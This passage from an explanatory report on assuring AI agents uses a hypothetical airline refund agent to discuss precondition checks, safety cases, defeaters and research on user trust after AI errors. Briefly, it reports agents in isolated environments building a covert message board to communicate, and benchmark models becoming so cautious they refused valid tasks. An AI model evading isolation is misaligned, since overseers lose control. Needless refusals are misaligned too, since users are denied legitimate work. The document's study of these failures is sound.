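A list like this works only if the airline learns about the change. A vendor may release an update without announcing it, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The profile therefore also has an expiry date, and its designers suggest that an organisation revoke it automatically after a set number of days unless someone renews it. Automatic expiry seems the safer default for an agent that depends on an outside vendor.

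The profile also requires evidence that people review the agent's decisions before approving them. If the records show reviewers approving almost everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings indicate. For the airline, useful signposts would be how long the employee spends on each refund and how often she changes or rejects a decision. A fall in her rejection rate could mean that she is reviewing less carefully or that the agent has improved, so the airline would have to check some of her approvals to find out which.

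### Agents that stop when a precondition is unmet

An agent can check some assumptions each time it acts. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that agents should pause when they lack what they need to act safely, say what is missing, and take a specific step to resolve it. Many benchmarks reward completed tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail can score higher than one that asks. *Designing for Doubt* describes three kinds of gap, which the refund agent could handle as follows.

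| Gap | Refund example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A required detail is missing. | A passenger has two bookings and doesn't say which one the claim concerns. | Ask which booking. |
| The agent can't confirm a fact. | The bank hasn't confirmed whether an earlier payment went through. | Check again, within set limits, then pass the case to staff. |
| The agent lacks authority. | The refund is above $500. | State the amount and payee, then wait for approval. |

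They tested the idea on seven models in 144 simulated tasks involving staff records and computer systems. In 120 tasks the correct action was to stop, and in the other 24 the agent had everything it needed to proceed. Each model worked with no special instructions, with a written instruction to be careful, or with separate software that checked the preconditions before each action.

| | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
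|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 51–80% | 25–92% |
| Written instruction | 63–83% | 4–83% |
| Separate software check | 88–91% | 75–92% |

The written instruction made some models so cautious that they were almost useless. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 safe tasks without the instruction, one with it, and 22 with the software check. Llama 3.1 8B, however, completed fewer tasks with the check (18) than with no instructions (22).

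Some of the remaining unsafe tasks may have caused no harm. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest that the blocking rate levelled off at about 90% because agents sometimes refused on their own, without triggering the check. But unnecessary stops would be a problem at scale. If the test's rates applied to 10,000 valid refund requests, the agent would fail to complete about 830 to 2,500 of them. Staff would have to handle many of these, which could overload the employee whose attention the airline also depends on.

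A software check covers only the preconditions that someone has specified. The refund agent would still deduct the old $100 fee unless a rule required it to confirm that the fare table was current.

### Assumptions that nobody lists

All these methods depend on somebody thinking of the right assumption or asking the right question. People tend to imagine failures like those they have seen, so some assumptions may be discovered only when they prove false. Dewar concedes that planners can't hope to identify every way a plan might fail. This limitation is especially serious for AI agents, which can behave in ways nobody has seen before.

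People can list an assumption without foreseeing what will break it. OpenAI's staff could have written down "agents in separate environments cannot communicate" and tested it without imagining that agents would build a message board through a software service. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could have asked whether the doors were shut without guessing that a crew member was asleep. Many incidents break ordinary assumptions like these, which fits RAND's observation that leaders are often surprised by things they had forgotten they were assuming.

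Hindsight makes this reply look stronger than it is. The assumption that failed is obvious after an accident, but beforehand it may have been one of hundreds. The torpedo experiment is better evidence because the teams wrote their lists from the plan, and the judges then compared the lists with what had happened. It suggests that a better method can reveal some, but not all, of the risks planners would otherwise miss.

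Testers can also estimate how often they would encounter a kind of failure they haven't seen yet. A classic method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the failures that have appeared exactly once:

chance of a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 refund tests, the estimated chance that the next request reveals a new kind would be about 1.2%. But a tester who keeps checking this estimate and stops as soon as it looks low may stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the tester checks it.

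On records of real coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, the method took an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. Using a cheaper, imperfect grader for most sessions reduced the number that needed a definitive check to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943. Refund requests are less varied than programming tasks, so the airline might need fewer tests for the same limit. But it would probably want a limit well below 10%, which would require more tests.

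The limit applies only if the test requests resemble those in use or differ from them in a known way, so a new scam could invalidate it. It also doesn't measure how serious an unseen failure would be. The airline therefore still needs hedging actions that work whatever the cause. A cap on daily payments limits the loss from a shared trick, a repeated payment or an error nobody has thought of.

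## Writing down the safety argument and looking for what defeats it

The airline now has test results, a list of assumptions and a cap on daily payments, but it still has to decide whether these justify using the agent. It can set out its reasoning in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Writing the argument down shows which conclusions rest on which evidence and lets critics challenge specific points.

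*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other British industries adopted it after their own disasters, as offshore oil did after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The regulator sets goals and each company argues that it has met them, because the company knows its own system best.

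Testing alone can rarely show that a system is safe enough. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. Showing by tests alone that an aircraft fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years. Regulators can approve aircraft because they also have reasons to think the design is sound, and a safety case has to state those reasons.

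### A small safety case for the refund agent

A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the agent does not pay strangers". Evidence is an observation, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims establish a larger one. The context is the setting in which the argument applies. An assumption is a claim explicitly labeled as accepted without further support.

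Suppose the context is refunds of up to $500 over the next six months, with the current model and fare rules. The top claim is that the agent is acceptably safe in that context, and three subclaims support it.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Paying invalid claims costs less than $20,000 a month. | Staff graded 2,000 past decisions. At the error rate they found, the cost would be $15,000. | The 2,000 requests resemble live ones. |
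| The agent does not pay strangers. | Testers posing as passengers made 500 attempts and got nothing. | The testers tried what real thieves would try. |
| Passengers with valid claims get their money within 30 days. | During a trial, staff settled all 150 appeals within 12 days. | Passengers whom the agent wrongly refuses will appeal. |

Bloomfield and Rushby call the statements in the last column side-claims. The case needs one more side-claim, that the three subclaims cover every serious harm the agent could cause. The airline could support it with the list of losses from an STPA. Bloomfield and Rushby want the subclaims and side-claims together to prove the claim above them. If they only make that claim likely, something is missing, and a hazard may have been overlooked.

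### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason a claim, piece of evidence or inference in a safety case may not hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds, and the refund case is vulnerable to all of them.

| Kind | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | An audit finds 12 passengers with valid claims who are still unpaid after 60 days. |
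| Undermining | The evidence | The staff who graded the 2,000 decisions could see what the agent had decided, so they may have missed errors. |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The testers guessed booking numbers, but a thief who had broken into a passenger's email could pass the identity check. |

Each kind calls for a different response. If the grading was poor, the airline can redo it. But another 500 attempts at guessing booking numbers wouldn't address the risk from stolen email accounts, even if every attempt failed.

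### Resolving a defeater

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the case (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*). Until someone resolves the doubt, that part and every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim, count as unsupported. So a single unresolved doubt about the graders is enough to hold up the launch.

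The airline may be able to refute the defeater. Suppose two employees regrade 300 of the decisions without seeing what the agent decided, and they find the same error rate. The doubt about the graders then no longer counts against the case, but the airline keeps it on file for anyone who later has the same worry.

If the defeater is true, the airline has to change the system, the argument or both. The 12 passengers did go unpaid, and none of them appealed. The airline could narrow its claim to passengers who appeal, but the others would still go unpaid. Instead, it requires staff to confirm every refusal before it goes out. That gives staff more work, so someone should now ask whether they can keep up.

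The airline may also accept a small remaining doubt if it states it explicitly. The worry about stolen email accounts is justified, so the airline lets the agent send money only to the card used to buy the ticket. A few passengers will have closed that card and may not receive their money. The airline estimates the loss at under $100 a month and records it as a residual risk. It could not have recorded the original problem as a residual risk, because *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires developers to eliminate all but negligible risks.

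The process ends when the people responsible are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. The same test determines whether an assumption is load-bearing.

Some engineers measure progress by counting the defeaters, or reasons for doubt, that they have resolved. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, treats confidence as the absence of doubt, so confidence grows as people eliminate reasons for doubt. A case with three defeaters, two of them resolved, would score 2|3. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that nobody has defined how much each resolved defeater should increase confidence. An author could also improve the score by adding trivial doubts and resolving them.

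### Defeater Cards

A resolved defeater can become a problem again, and the person who resolved it may have left by then. In June 2026, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, proposed a standard record for each one. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good documentation, and arranged the card around six questions. The airline's card for stolen email accounts might look like this:

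| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does it challenge? | The step from 500 failed attempts to "the agent does not pay strangers" |
| Why does it matter, and what does the reasoning assume? | A thief could collect refunds. The airline assumes that money sent to the original card reaches the passenger. |
| Who examined it? | A fraud analyst and a payments engineer |
| When does it arise? | When the airline adds another way to pay, such as bank transfer |
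| Where does it apply? | The identity check, for claims that arrive by email |
| How does the airline handle it? | It pays the original card only and compares payees with bookings every week. Closed cards remain a residual risk. |

The assumption and the trigger are the most useful entries. If the marketing department later offers refunds by bank transfer, whoever approves the change can see from the card that an old problem is open again. A list of changes that void an assurance would give a similar warning, but the card also records why the change matters.

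Gohar and colleagues' main example is a drone that combines readings from several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument relied on the sensors being backups for one another. But when they were badly calibrated, combining their readings amplified the errors they shared. The card lists the assumption that sensor noise is the same in every environment, and the trigger, glare or partial cloud. It lists the defeater as open because the remedy isn't available on every drone.

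The "underlying assumption" entry needs a clearer definition. Gohar and colleagues define it as a premise for interpreting evidence and judging whether the defeater is plausible. But in their drone example it is the mistaken premise of the safety argument, and in their example about circuits made of DNA it is a premise of the remedy. An organisation using the cards would benefit from recording these three kinds of premise separately.

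They have not yet tested the cards with users. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors fill in cards for minor problems and leave out serious ones.

### Defeaters in published safety cases

A checklist could make serious omissions harder. For Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, the team searched papers from 2004 to 2024 and sorted the defeaters they found into seven categories:

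- logical fallacies
- changes or faults in the operating context
- invalid evidence
- faulty requirements
- structural weaknesses, such as a missing backup
- deliberate attacks
- uncertainty, including causes nobody has thought of

The taxonomy is based on only six safety arguments from ten papers, including the team's own work on drones. Companies seldom publish their safety cases, and many of the papers that contained part of one mentioned no defeaters. The categories overlap, and the team did not rank them by frequency, so the taxonomy works better as a set of prompts than as a guide to where problems usually lie. For the refund agent, "faulty requirements" might prompt someone to check whether the fare rules cover the death of a passenger.

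### Putting a number on confidence

An executive who has to approve a launch may want to know how likely the top claim is to be true. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this probability for part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. It rested on seven parts: three links from evidence to subclaims, a side-claim for each link, and one side-claim for the whole.

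The refund case has the same seven parts. If all of them must hold and they are independent, the airline can multiply their probabilities. At 95% for each part,

confidence = 0.95⁷ ≈ 70%

Another method is to add up the doubts. If each of seven parts carries 5% doubt, the doubts total 35%, so overall confidence is at least 65%, whether or not the parts are independent. To reach 95% overall, each part would need about 99.3% confidence by either method. Barrett and colleagues consider that extremely hard to achieve for their claims, and a complete safety case would have many more parts.

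Multiplying invented probabilities of 60% to 90% for the parts gave the claim a probability of 17%, while adding the doubts gave a lower limit of zero. Removing one defeater raised the 17% to 25%, while removing another raised it only to 20%. Such comparisons can help a team decide which doubt to investigate first, if the inputs are roughly right.

Nobody could obtain the inputs reliably. Some depended on human behaviour under pressure, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini act as experts and estimate how likely eight defeaters were to be true. Repeated runs gave similar answers, mostly between 62% and 73%, but copies of one model may agree because they make the same mistakes. The method had done well on 100 general forecasting questions, which is only weak evidence that it works for cyberattacks.

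They also could not quantify the harm from attacks that nobody has seen yet. Adding any uncertain claim also lowers the total, so a thorough case can score worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using the numbers only for comparisons. Most practitioners seem to share these reservations. Barrett and colleagues report that of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

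### The Nimrod safety case

The main argument against safety cases is that people can write them to confirm what they already believe. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to the summary of the official review in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the most likely cause was that fuel overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe.

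The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case was full of errors and missed the most serious dangers, including the refuelling modification and the hot duct that contributed to the fire.

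Lack of time does not explain this, since the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave blaming a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the top claim had little reason to look for evidence against it.

The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Even 30 years without such a fire would, on its own, give only about a 50% chance of another 30. The review found that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the loss, so some of the safe years came before the last flaw existed.

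Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. He had the benefit of hindsight, but engineers could reasonably have been expected to find a hazard like fuel near a hot pipe. According to his later statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009), the Ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

### The dispute over AI safety cases

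Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) criticises how AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have adapted safety cases.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise these safety cases for starting too late. In many of them, developers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not revealed dangerous abilities or behaviour. Aircraft engineers also test finished engines, but they rely on design decisions made from the beginning to reduce danger. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model. For example, a developer might record why it removed material on biological weapons from the training data.

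They also find technical mistakes. In one template, no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. This seems less serious, because authors can add the missing steps, and Barrett and colleagues had already expanded this claim.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more basic objection. He thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, throughout development, and that his objection applies to documents written at the end to justify a decision, which they call "paper safety".

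The Nimrod's history is consistent with both views. Its safety case was written decades after the aircraft was designed, which supports starting earlier. But starting earlier might not have helped authors who were already sure the aircraft was safe. An AI company that has spent heavily on a model also has a strong reason to conclude that it is safe.

The alignment researchers have a partial defence. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers' tests are rigorous, and much of the work consists of early sketches. The criticism that they depart from established practice is also weaker because there is little evidence that the practice works. An airline faces an additional obstacle because it cannot see how its vendor trained the model. It would need to build on a safety case from the vendor, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*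 reports that developers of the most advanced models do not currently supply safety cases to customers.

### Independent challenge and other remedies

Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will argue for the conclusion they want. They propose having other people argue against it, as a prosecutor opposes a defence lawyer. The team first looks for defeaters in its own work, then colleagues from elsewhere in the company do so, and finally outsiders. The team revises the case after each round. In one example the paper cites, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. They caught this partly because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

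Independent challenge can also fail, as it did for the Nimrod team, which had an independent adviser. A challenger needs access to the evidence and enough time to examine it, and someone must be able to stop the launch if the objections hold up. After the review, the Ministry of Defence created a separate airworthiness authority. The airline could choose a challenger who had no part in buying the agent and have them report to someone who doesn't benefit from an early launch.

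Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but an AI model can now produce a coherent one that nobody understands. As another remedy, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that decision-makers write a short case about their own understanding, including a list of what they do not grasp and whether it matters. The paper's tests of that understanding have not yet been tried on anyone.

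### Whether safety cases reduce incidents

No study has convincingly shown that safety cases reduce incidents. Habli and colleagues, who advocate them, acknowledge that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence, and that organisations adopt safety cases because they seem sensible. Habli, who also co-wrote the criticism of AI safety cases, wants developers to follow the established method more closely.

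The effect of safety cases is hard to isolate because many industries adopted them after a disaster, when they were probably also changing their equipment, training and inspections. Accidents could have fallen afterwards because of any of these changes, or just because unusually bad years tend to be followed by better ones. The Nimrod review provides more direct evidence because it traces how one safety case failed to prevent one accident, but it can't show how many accidents other safety cases have prevented.

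As a more modest measure, the airline could record which defeaters its own team found before an outsider examined the case, then count the true ones the team missed and how many of those led to a change in the agent. If the outsider finds none, the case may be sound or the challenge may have been weak. Planting known errors, as in the refund reviewer's queue, would help the airline tell which.

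## How users' trust changes after they see an error

Even a good safety case allows some errors, and someone will eventually see one. Suppose the airline's employee discovers that the refund agent paid a claim it should have refused. To judge whether she then trusts the agent too little or too much, we need to know how much we can infer about its reliability from one error.

### How far trust should fall

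Suppose there are only two possibilities. A sound agent gets 1% of requests wrong, and an unsound one gets 20% wrong. The employee starts out 95% sure that the agent is sound. If it fails on the first request she checks, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence, gives:

chance that it is unsound = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 51%

A failure on the first request raises the chance that the agent is unsound from 5% to 51%, because an unsound agent is 20 times as likely to fail as a sound one. A success is much weaker evidence, since a sound agent succeeds 99% of the time and an unsound one 80% of the time. But after 50 successes in a row, the chance that the agent is unsound is about one in 800,000, and a failure on the next request raises it only to about one in 40,000.

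| What the employee has seen | Chance that the agent is unsound | Expected error rate on the next request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 2% |
| One failure | 51% | 11% |
| One failure and 13 successes, in any order | 6% | 2% |
| One failure and 14 successes, in any order | 5% | 2% |
| 50 successes, then one failure | 0.0025% | 1% |

This calculation can serve as a benchmark for the experiments below. It implies that trust should recover more slowly than it falls, because it takes about 14 successes to make up for one failure. It also implies that the order of successes and failures shouldn't affect trust, as long as the agent hasn't changed.

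### When a late failure justifies a large drop

The figure of 0.0025% assumes that the agent is the same one that produced the 50 successes. If the employee thinks there is a 2% chance that the vendor has just released an unannounced update that made the agent unsound, a failure on the next request raises that chance to 29%. If she knows that the vendor has replaced the model, she may learn almost nothing from the old record. In that case, her estimate of the chance that the agent is unsound returns to 5%, and a failure raises it to 51%.

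A long record of success also does little to preserve a user's trust after a kind of failure she thought impossible. Suppose she is 99% sure that an AI agent's identity check works. With a working check, the agent pays a stranger once in a million requests, and with a faulty one, once in a hundred. Even with a faulty check, the agent has a 61% chance of handling 50 requests without paying a stranger, so 50 successes only lower the chance that the check is faulty from 1% to 0.6%. A single payment to a stranger then raises that chance to 98%.

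Whether she should rely on the agent also depends on what its errors cost. If checking a decision costs $1 and always reveals an error, she should check a $50 refund when the chance of error is above 2%, and a $500 refund when it is above 0.2%. With an expected error rate of 1%, she should check only the larger one. An error that costs more than she expected can therefore be a good reason to check more, even if she has no reason to expect errors more often.

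### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's, particularly after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. The best-known evidence comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), as summarised in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025). People who saw an algorithm and a human forecaster make identical errors avoided the algorithm more readily, even when it had demonstrably outperformed the human and they had been told how accurate it was.

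Replacing an algorithm with something worse after seeing it make an error is the clearest over-reaction in the literature. The error may be a good reason to trust the algorithm less, but if it raises the algorithm's estimated error rate from 10% to 12%, the algorithm is still a better choice than a person who is wrong 15% of the time.

Penalising an algorithm more than a person for the same error is easier to defend, because a program may repeat the mistake whenever the same kind of case comes up, while a person may have been tired or distracted. Han and Ko describe another explanation, the "perfect automation schema", or the expectation that machines perform flawlessly. Someone with this expectation may reason correctly from a false assumption. If the employee believed that a sound agent made only one error in 10,000 requests, the first failure should make her 99% sure that the agent was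 unsound. Correcting her estimate of how often a sound agent makes errors would help more than telling her to be less emotional about them.

Other research has found algorithm appreciation, a preference for advice from algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice with different labels. According to Han and Ko, people gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, whether they were making visual estimates, forecasting business and geopolitical events, or making social judgments.

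Han and Ko found the same preference among 189 South Korean adults with experience of investment funds. Participants read the same fund recommendation, attributed either to certified experts or to an AI adviser. Average trust was 4.79 out of 7 for the AI adviser and 4.44 for the experts. Participants were also more willing to keep using the AI adviser (4.63) than the experts (4.12).

Han and Ko suggest that appreciation and aversion can coexist because people expect a lot from algorithms until they see one fail. Their explanation fits these findings, but people can also be averse to an algorithm that has made no visible error. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) gave 642 people dilemmas from a New York Times ethics column. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% preferred a human expert to an AI system such as ChatGPT.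 In a second group, which read labelled advice from both the columnist and GPT-4, 53.2% preferred the columnist's advice. In a third group, which read the same advice without labels, 46.3% did.

Part of the fall from 72.6% to 53.2% may be because the first group said whose advice they would like to receive, while the second said which advice was more useful. The second and third groups can be compared more cleanly, and there the label lowered the AI advice's share by about seven percentage points. The experiment can't show whether people over-react to errors, because it did not present any. It does suggest that the subject of the advice matters, and that some aversion to AI advice disappears once people can judge the advice for themselves.

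### A losing investment

In a second experiment, Han and Ko followed trust over three rounds of investment advice. All 294 participants received a good recommendation in the first round. In the second, two-thirds learned that their fund had lost money, and half of those then read an explanation. The loss lowered trust by about 0.95 points out of 7 in the researchers' statistical model. By the end of the third round, every group's average trust was higher than it had been after the first.

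| Group | Trust after round 1 | Trust after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Loss with an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Loss without an explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

The experiment found no reliable evidence that people lost more trust in the AI adviser than in the human one after an error. This does not fit the usual account of algorithm aversion, but with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

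Whether these participants over-reacted depends on how often a good adviser picks a losing fund. If good advisers do so 1% of the time and bad ones 20%, the chance that an adviser is bad should rise from 5% to 46% after a success followed by a loss, then fall only to 41% after another success. In that case, trust should have ended well below its first-round level, so participants under-reacted. But markets are noisy, and if good advisers' funds lose money 40% of the time and bad advisers' 50%, the loss should have barely changed participants' trust. In that case, the sharp fall in trust was an over-reaction and the recovery was correct.

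The experiment doesn't show which of these applies. The steady rise in the group without a loss further complicates the result, because it suggests ratings may drift upwards as people get used to the task.

### Errors made with high confidence

Many AI systems report how confident they are, so a confident error can damage trust in the confidence figures as well as in the answers. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), using a 60-round betting game. In each round, participants saw a question, a simulated AI system's answer and its stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether they were right. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could look them up. Participants made about 18,000 decisions, which implies roughly 300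 people.

In normal rounds, the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A control group saw only normal rounds. A second group saw ten normal rounds, then five wrong answers with confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more normal rounds. The second group bet about 5 cents on average and made correct decisions 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. After the errors, the second group's winnings grew by 4.0 cents a round, compared with 5.2 cents for the control group.

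People reacted less when the system was right but reported low confidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Change in bets after the errors | Average bet after round 40 | Correct decisions after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | −0.5 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | −0.8 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | −1.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
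| 7 | −1.2 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | −0.9 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

The change after a single error could easily be due to chance. After five errors, bets were still low at the end of the game, which Dhuliawala and colleagues interpret as lasting damage to trust.

Much of this caution was reasonable. In normal rounds, answers with at least 70% confidence were always right, so a confident error had seemed impossible. By the end of the game, a typical participant in the five-error group had seen about 14 confident answers that were right and five that were wrong. Someone who gave every round equal weight would then expect a confident answer to be right about 74% of the time, while someone in the control group would have seen no confident errors. Participants also did not know that the run of errors was over.

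After round 40, the group that saw five errors made almost as many correct decisions as the control group, but its bets had not recovered. A user going by a simple count of past results would reject confident answers for about nine rounds after the five errors, then accept them again.

The size of the bets is hard to interpret, however. A bet won or lost the same amount, so a player trying to win as much as possible should have bet the full 10 cents whenever the odds were better than even. No group came close to this. Participants also bet on their own decisions, so someone who had learned to expect wrong answers could bet heavily against the system. This may be why nine errors lowered bets less than five did. The low bets show that participants were cautious, but don't establish that they trusted the system less than they should have.

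### Timing and severity

Freel and colleagues tested whether the timing and seriousness of an error affect users' trust. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for threats or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI system classify 14 images and learned the right answer after each one. The system made at most one error, which was always a false alarm. Participants rated their trust only at the end, on a five-point scale.

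| Type of error | On the first image | On the last image | At a random point between | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

The last column gives a rough idea of how much the averages can differ by chance. Neither group in it saw an error, so severity should not have affected their averages, which still differ by 0.14.

Minor errors had no visible effect on trust, and the benchmark gives little reason to expect one. After one failure in 14 images, the chance that the system is unsound is 6%, compared with 0.3% after 14 successes. The expected error rate is therefore about 2% instead of 1%, and few people could express that difference on a five-point scale.

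A severe error on the last image reduced trust the most, but the gap between severe errors on the first and last images was only 0.26 points and was not among the significant differences that Freel and colleagues reported. They found that severe late errors reduced trust compared with no error, but not that people forgive early ones more readily. Earlier robot experiments that they review also had mixed results on whether early or late errors do more harm. If late errors do reduce trust more, this could reflect recency bias, the habit of giving recent events too much weight. By the benchmark, an error on the first image and an error on the last should leave the same level of trust, because the full record is identical. But a late error could also mean that the system has just got worse, and the participants had no later images to reassure them.

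The effect of severity isn't clear evidence that users over-reacted either. On the questionnaire, participants rated whether using the system was risky and could have negative consequences, so a severe error was a good reason to give a lower score. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

The study's claim that people are less forgiving in military settings warrants caution. Compared with no error, a severe error on the last image lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military scenario, which was statistically significant, and by 0.55 points in the social media scenario, which was not. However, the effects of timing and severity did not differ reliably between the two scenarios.

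### When AI corrects a human adviser

People may also see an AI system catch someone else's error. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), Kim, Daneshi and colleagues had 157 people play students choosing courses with a human adviser. In half the conditions, the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid. Depending on the condition, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

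Trust in the adviser still fell a lot after the error. The adviser's average rating dropped from about 85 to 64 out of 100 when no AI was involved, and from 83 to 67 when the adviser asked the AI assistant to check. Students were also less willing to return to an adviser who had made an error. Trust in the AI assistant did not rise reliably after it caught the error, and there was no reliable evidence that the assistant's presence reduced the loss of trust in the adviser.

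The assistant got no credit, and the benchmark suggests that it deserved very little. If a sound checker catches 99% of errors and an unsound one catches 80%, one catch lowers the chance that the checker is unsound only from 5% to 4%. A lapse by an adviser with no track record is much stronger evidence than one catch. The students were right to change their view of the adviser more than their view of the AI assistant, although we can't tell whether the adviser's rating fell too far. The assistant was never wrong, so the study didn't test how people react to AI errors.

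The same asymmetry could arise at the airline. If passengers learn that the automatic check stopped one of the employee's mistakes, they may trust her less without trusting the check more. She would then have a reason to keep quiet about such corrections, even though the airline needs to know about them.

### Apologies, promises, denials and explanations

Trust repair is what a system or its maker says or does to restore trust after a failure. Researchers usually distinguish four kinds of message. For each kind, the table shows what would justify the employee in trusting the agent more.

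| Message | Example from the refund agent | What would justify more trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "Sorry, I paid the wrong claim." | Better decisions afterwards |
| Promise | "I will check the fare rules twice from now on." | A real change in how the agent works |
| Denial | "The claim was valid." | Proof that the claim was valid |
| Explanation | "I misread the partner airline's fares." | Evidence that this was the cause |

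No single type of message is best at repairing trust after every error. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found mixed results for all four types it covered. In one study the paper summarises, an apology helped when people attributed a robot's error to a lack of competence. In another, the most effective explanation blamed outside factors, and the least effective admitted a failure of integrity.

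*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 students worked with a four-legged robot on construction tasks. The robot delivered foam bricks in one task and counted the bricks in storage in another. In each task, it first succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage, and their average rating before working with the robot was 65.3.

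| Task | After success | After failure | After the apology | After a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 61.0 |

After the apology, participants regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Since every participant received the apology, we don't know how much trust would have recovered without one. People might have calmed down anyway, or given a more moderate answer because somebody asked them again.

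In the delivery task, ratings of the robot's warmth, such as how friendly and supportive it seemed, rose to the high 70s after the apology, higher than before the experiment began. Ratings of its competence fell to the low 50s after the failure and recovered only to the low 60s. The robot had done no further work between the failure and the apology, so participants had little new evidence that it had become more competent, though they could reasonably find it more pleasant for apologising.

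Webb and colleagues tested an explanation that contained useful information. They had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot. Halfway through, the robot refused to help because it was leading someone out of the building, which the player could not see. Half of the players received only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

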